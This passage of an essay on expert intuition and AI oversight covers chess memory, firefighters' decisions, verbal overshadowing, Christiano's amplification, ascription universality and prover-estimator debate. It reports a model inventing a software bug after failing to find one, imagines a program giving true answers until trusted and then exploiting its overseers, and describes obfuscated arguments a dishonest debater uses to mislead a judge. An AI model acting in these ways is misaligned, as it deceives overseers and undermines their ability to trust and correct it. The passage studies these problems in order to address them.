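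With only three players, the result for random positions was uncertain. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments of this kind in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (1996). In 12 of them, the strongest players remembered more of the random boards than the weakest. The advantage was small, about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with five on real positions. Sala and Gobet found a similar advantage in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (2016), which added studies from other fields, such as music and programming. The correlation between expertise and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after they corrected for weak results that researchers may not have published.

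A random board has no overall plan for a master to take in, so her small advantage in remembering it probably comes from recognising small groups of pieces that occur by chance. Even a holistic judgment that feels like a single glance may therefore depend on many small parts. But these parts would be of little use to a worker in a decomposition tree who has not spent years learning them.

Remembering a position is also different from choosing a move. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that the theory of chunks neglected *search*, in which a player works through possible moves and replies. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, a response to Holding, argues that his own theory lacks mechanisms that recognition could provide. A player who searches still needs a way to decide which moves to examine.

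### One option at a time

Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting crews make decisions when they have no time to compare a list of options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, and it was enough. The researchers had expected them to compare just two.

Klein called this process a *recognition-primed decision*. The commander recognises the type of fire, thinks of a plausible action and imagines carrying it out. If she pictures her crew taking a hose up the main stairs and realises that smoke would stop them, she may change the plan to use an outside ladder. If that wouldn't work either, she moves on to the next most plausible action. She acts as soon as she finds a plan that seems good enough.

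Part of this process could be split among several people. Once the commander has proposed the stairs, someone else could ask whether smoke would block them. The recognition that made her think of the stairs would be harder to delegate. Starting a tree by listing every option and comparing their merits, as in the example of the two transit designs, would be quite different from how the commander reasoned.

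These field studies are better evidence of how respected experts decide than of how often they are right. Researchers usually identified experts by asking the experts' colleagues, who might say that a fire would have spread less if a particular officer had been in charge. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that judging experts by reputation is a weaker standard than comparing them with the best available formula, which may outperform even someone who is much better than a novice.

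### Regularity, practice and confidence

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs two conditions. The environment must contain stable regularities, so that what the expert can observe reliably predicts what will happen. The expert must also have had a good opportunity to learn those regularities, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Fires probably meet the first condition, because a building is likely to show signs of weakness before it collapses. The price of an individual stock probably doesn't, because traders would already have acted on any public information that could predict it, and changed the price. Long-term political forecasting doesn't seem to meet the condition either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blamed the task rather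 than the experts, since large historical developments may be too complex for anyone to predict.

An environment can be regular without being certain. A skilled poker player loses many hands but can still learn which bets pay off over time. When the regularities are very weak, however, a formula has an advantage over intuition because it uses them consistently.

An expert's confidence doesn't show whether her judgment meets these conditions. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After watching and interviewing a candidate, he felt that he knew the person and could tell how well they would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate.

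Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often comes from how well the information fits together, even if the information is poor. A manager who hears the same rumour about an applicant from three people may feel sure of it, even if all three heard it from one source. People also don't notice where their intuitions come from, so a lucky guess can feel the same as a skilled judgment. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at several top American universities gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones, although they could have checked it by adding two numbers.

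### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Practice can make intuition worse if the feedback is misleading. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (Hogarth, 2002) distinguishes *kind* learning environments, where people get accurate and prompt feedback, from *wicked* ones, where feedback is missing or misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe Hogarth's example of a doctor in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by touching their tongues, and they did fall ill. But he never washed his hands, so he was infecting them himself, and every new case made him more confident in his intuition.

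People's decisions can also keep them from seeing evidence of their mistakes. An employer sees how well the people she hired do, but not how well the applicants she rejected would have done. If she rejects every applicant with an unusual career, she won't learn that some of them were excellent, even after twenty years of hiring.

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on which professions develop real expertise. Kahneman and Klein summarise his findings:

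| Performance | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

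Shanteau associated expertise with features such as predictable outcomes and good feedback. He also thought it helped if the thing being judged stayed the same, as a soil sample does. Most of the professions with poor results have to predict what people will do, often long in advance.

Kahneman and Klein suspected that most professions belong in the last row. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether someone's intuition is reliable. In a decomposition tree, each question could go to someone who has shown skill at that kind of judgment, provided that somebody knows the limits of each person's skill.

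### How the question is presented

Whether people use intuition also depends on how the problem is presented. Hammond (1980) proposed in *The Integration of Research in Judgment and Decision Theory* that thinking lies on a continuum between intuition and analysis, and that a task's features push people towards one end or the other. Many overlapping visual clues that appear at once should encourage intuition, while a few separate measurements and a known rule should encourage analysis.

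Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984), in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition*, had 21 highway engineers judge the beauty, safety and traffic capacity of 40 roads in Colorado. The engineers worked first from film strips, then from bar graphs of the roads' measurements, and finally by writing a formula for each quality. The researchers rated how analytical each engineer's thinking was, using signs such as how consistent his judgments were and whether he made a few large errors or many small ones. Nineteen of the 21 engineers thought more analytically as the task became more analytical. The way the researchers presented a road seemed to affect an engineer's thinking at least as much as which quality he was judging.

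It is less clear which kind of thinking was more accurate. Hammond and colleagues emphasised that 11 of 20 engineers judged capacity better from the film strips or bar graphs than with their own formulas, as did 11 of 21 for safety. But this compares the formula with the better of two other methods. If all three had been equally good, the formula would have been the most accurate for only about a third of the engineers, and it was the most accurate for nearly half. For beauty, where the researchers expected intuition to do best, the formula was the most accurate for 18 of 21. However, the engineers always wrote their formulas last, so practice may have improved them.

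Small slips sometimes made the formulas fail badly. One engineer meant to give some factors a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, so the factors he considered least important counted most. Another added an extra minus sign, and his formula's answers had a correlation of −0.57 with the true capacities. After the researchers corrected this slip and a smaller one, the correlation was 0.88, the best of the group.

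Intuition can catch mistakes like these. Hogarth imagines a shopper who hears at the till that her groceries cost $2,376.53. She hasn't added up the prices, but she knows from how full her trolley is that the bill should be around $100. A worker in a decomposition tree who sees only two numbers to multiply has no such expectation, and would need someone to provide a plausible range. The shopper's impression feels complete but uses only the trolley's fullness, so it would miss one very expensive bottle of wine.

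### Chess without search

A computer can learn chess under nearly ideal conditions, because the rules never change and it can get feedback on millions of positions. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained a neural network to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess program, would score possible moves. Stockfish finds its scores by searching through many continuations. The network scored each legal move without searching and played the one with the highest score, and it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against people.

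The network may still look ahead to some extent. Later in 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied a different chess network and found evidence that it represented future moves internally even when it ran without a search program.

This training is similar to distillation, and it shows that a fast judgment can capture much of what a slow procedure works out, at least in chess. But Ruoss and colleagues could rely on Stockfish for good answers. A model that learns from a tree of human workers will also learn the tree's mistakes, and for a question such as whether to have a medical procedure, nobody has a source of answers as reliable as Stockfish to check the model against.

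### Testing a judgment that nobody can split

Supervisors could still use an intuitive judgment as one step in a larger task if they tested the person who makes it. The most direct test is her record on comparable cases where she wrote down her answers before anyone knew the outcome. The record has to be long enough to rule out luck. Someone who is right 90% of the time has about a 12% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right, but a 0.5% chance of getting 50.

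The supervisors should also find out how she learned. If she heard quickly whether she was right, and heard about the cases she rejected as well as those she accepted, she had a fair chance to develop real skill. An employer could get better feedback by occasionally hiring someone she would normally turn down.

It also helps to give her the same cases twice. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between her first and second verdicts, and her random errors on the two occasions are unrelated, then her accuracy in the lens model, *rₐ*, has an upper limit:

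$$r_a \leq \sqrt{r_{12}}$$

If an expert judges the same cases twice and her two sets of verdicts correlate at 0.49, her verdicts can't correlate with the outcomes above 0.7. Supervisors can use this test even where they can't measure success. But consistent verdicts don't show that an expert is accurate, because she may make the same mistake every time. The test also requires that she not remember her first answers. Hammond and colleagues showed their engineers some roads twice but couldn't use the results to compare the methods, because the engineers recognised the roads in the film strips.

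A track record is hard to collect when the events being judged are rare. If one report in a thousand conceals a serious danger, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 reports to see 20 dangerous ones. A reviewer who calls every report harmless will still be right 99.9% of the time. Supervisors could give reviewers practice by planting dangerous reports, but this will help only if the planted reports resemble the real ones.

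Slow outcomes cause a similar problem. If it takes ten years to find out whether a transit system's design was good, a planner may learn the results of only three or four decisions in her career. She can get earlier feedback on construction costs or the number of passengers in the first month, and may become very good at predicting those without becoming any better at choosing a design.

New situations are harder still, because an expert's track record may no longer apply. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel supports have unexpectedly lost their heat protection. A real expert can often tell that a case is unusual and that she should stop relying on her first impression, but only if something looks unusual. For example, someone who reviews an AI system's reports may learn that clumsy explanations tend to accompany wrong answers. If the next version's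 explanations are equally smooth for right and wrong answers, her intuition will stop working without any visible sign in the reports.

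## Can a learned intuition be turned into reasons that others can check?

Supervisors who can't test an expert's record can ask her to explain her verdict. If a reviewer says a report looks wrong because two of its cost estimates disagree, another worker can compare the estimates. But the reviewer may be mistaken about what made her suspicious, so the other worker might be checking a reason that had nothing to do with her hunch.

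### Reasons people invent

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe why they made a choice. In one study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but they picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and when an interviewer suggested it, nearly all of them denied that it could have affected their choice.

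In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" became more likely to say Tide when asked to name a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people asked to explain a choice give a plausible theory of why anyone would make it. As evidence, they noted that people who had only read about an experiment often suggested the same reasons as those who had taken part. Supervisors may therefore learn nothing from an expert's explanation that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

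The researchers chose situations in which the real influence was hard to notice, so their results don't show how often people are wrong about what influences their ordinary judgments. Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report what they are attending to during a task more reliably than they explain their reasons afterwards. Supervisors might learn more by asking an expert to think aloud as she works than by asking her later why she reached her verdict.

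### When explaining makes a judgment worse

Asking people to put a judgment into words can also change it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*, showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described the face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up of photographs.

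In 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment, following a plan they had registered in advance. Describing the face lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points when people did it right after the video, and by 16 points when they did it 20 minutes later. The effect seems real, but it depends heavily on timing. The robber was in every line-up, so the experiment can't show whether describing his face harmed people's memories or only made them less willing to choose anyone.

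In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) found a similar effect on taste. They asked students to rate five strawberry jams that experts had ranked for *Consumer Reports*. The average correlation with the experts' rankings was 0.55 for students who simply tasted the jams, and 0.11 for students who listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating them. The experiment was small, and a student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong.

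Putting advice into words can improve judgment. The novices who read a page about where to look on a chick became much more accurate. But someone had found the right feature before writing that page, whereas the jam tasters had to come up with their own reasons on the spot. Recording an expert's verdict before asking her to explain it is a sensible precaution. A decomposition tree that passed on only her reasons would lose the original verdict.

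### Teaching a chess program's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can record all the activity inside a neural network, which they cannot do with an expert's brain. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its network, so part of what it had learned was already familiar to chess players.

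Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that human players lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations and selecting one. Its network turns each position in these continuations into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for simple patterns in the numbers that consistently separated the chosen continuation from weaker ones. They called each pattern a *concept*, since it might represent whatever made the chosen continuation better.

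Many of the candidate concepts were familiar or applied to only one position. To remove these, Schut and colleagues checked whether each concept could help a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of those left, because patterns in AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns in human games did.

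Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
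|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and worse on two. Schut and colleagues called the study a proof of concept because it was small and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. To test this, researchers could show other players a random selection of AlphaZero's surprising moves and see whether those players improve as much.

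The researchers taught by example because their method doesn't produce a description in words. They tried to describe one concept themselves, as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but warned that their description might be incomplete.

Individual moves were easier to explain. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first put it on a more aggressive square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later White could sacrifice the queen, which worked only because the pawn's advance had weakened Black's king. A strong player can check this by working through the moves with and without the pawn's advance.

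The grandmasters could thus learn to use an idea and check the moves it led to in a particular position, even though nobody could fully state the idea.

### What a language model can put into words

A language model should be easier to question than a chess program, because it already produces words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which of a model's internal representations it can report, working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the reportable representations to the thoughts that people can describe and control, as opposed to the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

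A model reads text in units called *tokens*, which are often whole words. At each token, a series of layers updates a list of numbers called the *activation*. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to the activation at one layer would affect what the model says, either immediately or later. The average effect for layer ℓ is the matrix

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

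Here *h* with the subscript ℓ,*t* is the activation at layer ℓ and token *t*, and *h* with the subscript final,*t′* is the last layer's activation at that token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 texts. The researchers could use this matrix to translate any activation into a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say. Averaging over many texts picks out concepts the model could mention in the right circumstances, even if it doesn't mention them in the current text.

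When Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the component for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

These reportable components accounted for at most 10% of the activation's variance, but they had a large effect on reasoning. In 90 questions with an unstated middle step, like the spider, Gurnee and colleagues divided the representation of that step into a reportable part and the rest. Swapping the reportable part for that of another concept changed the answer to match the new concept 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, but only 6% when they stopped the change from spreading to the reportable part.

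Other abilities didn't depend on the reportable part. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its component for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

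The model could also break lines at the right width without any reportable count of the characters. A count appeared when the researchers asked how long the lines were, and altering it changed the model's answer. Altering it in the same way while the model was writing did not change where the lines broke. The model could therefore report the line length, but its report did not show how it had been breaking the lines. The shoppers' explanations of how they had chosen their stockings had a similar problem.

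Supervisors could still watch the lists of words for signs of trouble. In one session, a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" and "fake" appeared in the lists before the model had written anything that suggested deception. However, a list doesn't show how its words are related, and it may miss concepts that take several tokens to name. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a model might carry out a well-practised misbehaviour without using the reportable components. This is a particular concern for intuitions, which people usually acquire through long practice.

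### Knowing whatever a computation knows

Christiano wanted overseers to meet a stricter standard. Roughly, an overseer *epistemically dominates* a computation if she knows enough that learning its beliefs would not improve her own. Overseers have to *ascribe* these beliefs to the computation because it may not store them as sentences. Suppose an AI system recommends a transit design, and some part of its processing has detected that the tunnels will flood. An overseer who dominates the system would know about the flooding even if the recommendation doesn't mention it. A method of reasoning is *ascription universal* if it lets an overseer dominate any computation, given enough resources.

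Christiano assumed that HCH, the idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves, could do this with little overhead. If HCH could simulate a computation in *N* steps, it would need only *kN* steps to dominate it, where *k* is fairly small. If *k* were 10, for example, HCH would need ten million steps to dominate a computation it could simulate in one million.

Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the computation, by working out how and why it succeeds and then reproducing its reasoning. He found this plausible but saw no reason to expect it to be quick, because people might have to untangle opaque algorithms and develop new theories to explain them. For a theorem-proving program with intuitions like Ramanujan's, they might first need a good theory of how to judge unproved mathematical claims. If the number of steps needed grew with the square of *N*, reverse-engineering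 the computation of one million steps would take a trillion steps. Overseers could reject any computation they failed to understand within *kN* steps, but this might rule out the most capable systems.

Christiano's standard allows an overseer to trust an intuition because it works. If a program's conjectures keep turning out to be true, she can use that record as evidence for the next one without knowing where they come from. But the record would look the same if the program were right only when someone could check. A program that intended to exploit its overseers later might give true answers until they trusted it. To rule this out, the overseers would need to know what was happening inside the program.

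Wei Dai raised the further problem that overseers who understood everything a model was doing throughout training would in effect be programming it by hand, one small adjustment at a time. He doubted that anyone could build competitive AI systems under that restriction.

### A false conclusion with no visible mistake

Even an AI system that knows a conclusion is false may be unable to find the mistake in the argument for it. In debate, a dishonest player can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*, which splits an easy question into subclaims so difficult that nobody can find the false one. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments arose on their own in debate experiments.

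*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with prime numbers. Suppose *x* is a 200-digit product of two primes of about 100 digits each. A fast test can show that *x* isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor.

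Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of Alice's ten claims is false, but neither of them knows which. If he challenges one of the ranges, she divides it into ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. Bob would have to guess correctly about 100 times in a row to reach the factor. He will almost certainly challenge a true statement, and the judge will side with Alice.

The judge can't reject every argument in which Bob fails to find a mistake, because Bob would also fail to find one in a correct argument. An earlier version of debate avoided this problem by making the players write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. But debate was attractive mainly because nobody would have to write or read that much.

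### Putting probabilities on the steps

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob doesn't have to find the false step. He only has to say how likely each step is to be true. Alice, the prover, then has to show that his estimates are wrong. A debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice's initial reward is larger, on average, if Bob's estimate favours her answer.
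2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into subclaims, and a fixed rule determines which answer they would support.
3. Bob estimates the probability of every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim as true or false, and the rule turns the result into an answer. Alice gains or loses points depending on how this compares with Bob's earlier estimate.
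5. Alice picks one subclaim to split further, and they repeat the process, with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the estimate she can dispute.
6. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

Apart from a weight that grows in later rounds, Alice's score for a round is

$$a(z - p)$$

where *p* is Bob's estimate, *z* is 1 if the answer comes out as yes and 0 if it comes out as no, and *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Suppose Bob's estimate is 0.6 and Alice says it is too low. She gains 0.4 if the answer is yes and loses 0.6 if it is no. If the true probability is 0.6, she gains nothing on average:

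$$0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$$

Alice can therefore profit only if she knows in which direction Bob is wrong.

In the argument about *x*, Bob can give the claim that *x* is prime a probability of zero. If the factor seems equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges, he can also give each of Alice's subclaims a probability of 0.9. These estimates are consistent because he is certain that exactly one subclaim is false. Alice doesn't know which one either, so she can't choose a range where he is badly wrong, and she loses the debate even though nobody has found a factor.

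Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't exploit much on average, whatever argument she makes. Their method repeatedly adjusts his estimates in response to errors Alice can detect. They describe the computation Bob needs as comparable to Alice's, but their bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her arguments into very few subclaims at a time.

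### Arguments that survive small errors

Bob could also try to defeat a correct argument by giving many of its subclaims slightly low probabilities. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of coming out wrong, stability requires that

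$$P(\text{the conclusion comes out wrong}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. This must hold even if the errors fall in the most damaging combination.

Suppose that 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice claims that most studies support it. Her claim is false only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. For that to happen every time, each supporting study must have at least a one in four chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. In an argument with ten steps that must all be true, a one in ten chance of error in each step could make the conclusion wrong every time, if exactly one step failed on each occasion, so ρ is 10. Alice's argument about *x* has this form, and so does a mathematical proof that she splits into ten steps.

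Alice can sometimes make an argument more stable by adding evidence. For example, if she has written software, she can supply many overlapping tests so that her claim doesn't depend on any one of them. Bob can give low probabilities to the parts of the code where bugs seem likely, without having to find a bug.

If Alice can't find a stable argument, she will lose even when she is right. But Bob can still defeat false arguments that are unstable, so the assumption limits how useful the method is, not how safe it is. Even with a stable argument, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average score of only

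$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

where *d* is the number of levels. With five levels, this is about 1 in 4,000 when ρ is 4 and one in a million when ρ is 10. Developers might find it hard to train a model on such a small reward.

The original proof contained an error that came from its definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected it, and the revised version appeared in July 2026. The result is still a theorem about idealised players, and it assumes that training brings AI systems close to their best strategies.

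The theorem also assumes that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her argument. A system that recognised a good chess plan or a seriously ill patient, but couldn't break its judgment into subclaims it could answer correctly, would have no guarantee of winning.

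## Can many workers with short memories learn what one person learns over years?

People who can't break a judgment into steps have often spent years learning to make it, but no worker in a decomposition tree has that long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, challenged Christiano's proposal on this point. He imagined intelligent workers who live for only one day. Each starts out knowing arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how a large group of them could invent *Hessian-free optimisation*, a method for training neural networks, without merely running a program they don't understand.

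A computer trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine the network's output. It can choose better adjustments if it knows how the slope of the error changes in every direction. The full table of these changes, called the *Hessian*, has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so the Hessian-free method computes only the table's effect on one direction at a time.

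Yudkowsky chose this example because it has no obvious everyday comparison. People can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor would let someone without calculus use the Hessian-free method in a design. Even if a good metaphor existed, that person would be very unlikely to think of it.

The calculation itself can be simple. One version measures the slope *g* at the current weights *w*, measures it again a small distance ε along the direction *v*, and compares the two:

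$$Hv \approx \frac{g(w+\varepsilon v)-g(w)}{\varepsilon}$$

This formula needs two lists of a million numbers instead of a table of a trillion. A worker who learned algebra this afternoon could do its subtraction and division. But she would have no reason to write it down, because she has never encountered the problem about changing slopes that it solves. If calculus takes 200 hours to learn and each worker has eight, 25 workers could each study a different part of the course, but none of them would know calculus.

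### Why the workers get only a day

As Yudkowsky understood it, Christiano's scheme limits how long each worker spends on a task because training data takes so much labour to produce. The scheme trains a model to imitate the workers, so it needs many examples of their work. Ten thousand examples that take a day each would require about 40 years of labour, and ten thousand that take a month each would require more than 800. A model that imitates single days of work can learn only abilities that show within a day.

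He thought this made the scheme unsafe as well as weak, because if nobody in the tree understands Hessian-free optimisation, nobody can tell whether the tree is using it to do good or harm.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming good parts always make a good whole. He thought a system turns against people because something in it is optimising for the wrong thing, and he hoped to make harmless workers more capable by combining them without introducing such optimisation. He accepted that amplification could never do better than one person thinking for an unlimited time, but he expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers.

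Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about whether thinking can be split up. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good work, but doubted that people who lasted only a day could replace them. Christiano wanted to settle the matter by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so he suggested looking for simpler tasks on which their predictions would differ.

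In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is fundamentally beyond human understanding. Hessian-free optimisation is clearly within human understanding, since people invented it. The question is whether a group can understand something that no member has enough time to learn.

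### Notes that refer to other notes

Workers could pass on what they learn by writing it down. In the discussion of *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano described a tree's knowledge as messages that refer to other messages. A note about a user might state that in situations of type A, she mostly cares about B, unless the system could influence C. A, B and C would each refer to another large set of notes, which a worker could open when needed.

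A note about training a network might similarly advise moving the weights against the *slope*, and by less where the *curvature* is high. A worker who had never heard of curvature could ask a colleague to open that note and explain it. She might understand every sentence this way and still be unable to invent anything. To see that two slopes can replace the whole table, she would have to think about slopes, curvature and the size of the table together, and learning any one of them properly might take her whole day.

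Some expertise would also fill many notes. A chess master may know 50,000 patterns, and a worker who read one a minute for eight hours a day would need 104 days to read them all. The tree could split the list among 104 workers and ask each which patterns appear on the board, but someone would then have to decide which matches mattered, which is also part of the master's skill.

Notes may also record a lesson too narrowly. Zhu, who took part in the same discussion, described an awkward friend who went on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and read from them when he was stuck. Telling the friend to leave the slips at home is much easier than explaining what was wrong with them in a way that would prevent similar mistakes. Christiano thought that such examples show how much people know implicitly, but not that an AI system must represent things as people do to be safe.

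Christiano also allowed for notes that the workers didn't fully understand. A note could record that one thing tends to follow another. The workers would then know what to expect without knowing why, as a sailor may know that a certain sky brings rain. This lets a tree collect regularities that nobody can explain, but it does little to help the workers decide when a regularity will stop holding.

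### Asking someone who already knows

A tree could also get its knowledge from outside, as Christiano suggested for a system that had lost its native French. It could then distil what it learned into a state it keeps, which could be as expressive as anything it might have learned another way. He acknowledged that the system would still have to weigh the benefits of outside information against the risk of being misled.

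This is a reasonable plan for calculus. The workers could find a textbook, compare it with others and ask a mathematician about any conflict. They would understand why they trusted the source, even where they couldn't follow it. But somebody had to invent Hessian-free optimisation before anyone could look it up, so this plan would not meet Yudkowsky's challenge.

Wei Dai again asked what literal-minded workers would add, this time to an ordinary machine learning system trained on the same sources. He also objected that learning from an outside expert raises the same problem as learning from the overseer. Long exchanges might corrupt the expert, and the system would then learn a corrupted version of her knowledge. Short exchanges would miss much of what she knows.

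He was especially worried about knowledge of what people value. People partly inherit this knowledge and partly build it up over a lifetime, through changes in the brain that nobody fully understands. A method that the workers improvised might be much worse. Christiano replied that people also start with informal ideas about values and gradually make them more precise. A system that reached its limits could report that it doesn't know or hand the problem to some other process. Wei Dai pointed out that the system would first have to recognise those limits, which may require the judgment it lacks.

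### Learning by arithmetic

The workers could instead carry out a learning algorithm by hand. Suppose they want to predict *y* from *x* by multiplying *x* by a weight *w*. After each example, they change the weight by a fixed rule:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(wx - y)\,x$$

Here η controls the size of the change. If *w* is 1, η is 0.1 and the example is *x* = 2, *y* = 6, the prediction is 2. This is 4 too low, so the rule raises the weight to 1.8. Repeating the example raises it to 2.28, then to about 2.57, and the weight approaches 3.

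A different worker could do each step, and nobody would need to remember the earlier ones. With a single weight, the last worker can read off what the group learned, that *y* is three times *x*. If the workers trained a network with a million weights the same way, they could learn something as complicated as calculus or French, but the result would be a million numbers.

A worker who knows some statistics may understand why the rule reduces the error, so she is better off than a clerk who runs a program without understanding it. But she still doesn't understand what the group has learned, only how it learns. Developers of ordinary neural networks are already in this position.

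### What AlphaGo Zero had and a tree lacks

Distillation gives a tree of workers another kind of memory. Each worker still forgets everything after a day, but a model trained on the tree's answers keeps what it learned, and the next round of workers can use that model. If a tree of people who know algebra could answer simple questions about slopes, its model could answer them at once, and the next tree could start with that model.

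Christiano modeled this on AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learns to predict the results of its own search. He explains in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that the program runs 1,600 steps of search for each move, guided by one function that predicts the move it will eventually choose and another that predicts who will win.

Yudkowsky objected that the search depended on a formal measure of winning. He imagined a Go-playing network that improves its move the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to go straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, run the second for another 200 rounds, and repeat the process. If the original network stops improving after 150 rounds, the new networks will only reach the same level faster, and the developers won't know this unless someone scores the games.

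The rules of Go determine who wins even when both players move at random, so the program can learn from a simulated game however badly it plays. By contrast, workers who share a mistaken idea about calculus may consult each other many times without correcting it. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the reason for his experiments. He and his colleagues described their method as close to the existing method *Expert Iteration*, except that theirs uses no external reward.

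The Go example also obscures the difference between capability and alignment. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people often measure a Go program's success on a single scale. A program that plays better is also doing more of what its designers wanted, but a more capable adviser on medical procedures might not be. In *Capability amplification* (2019), Christiano himself judged that the part of his scheme that combines workers to make them more capable was less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

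It is also unclear how much of a distilled model's knowledge the workers would understand. Christiano planned to have the model work with compressed versions of the notes, which supervisors could unpack to check something. Unpacking helps only if the notes contained the knowledge. Wei Dai asked whether a model distilled from a tree of translators would be any less opaque than one trained directly on pairs of sentences.

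### Searching for the right notes

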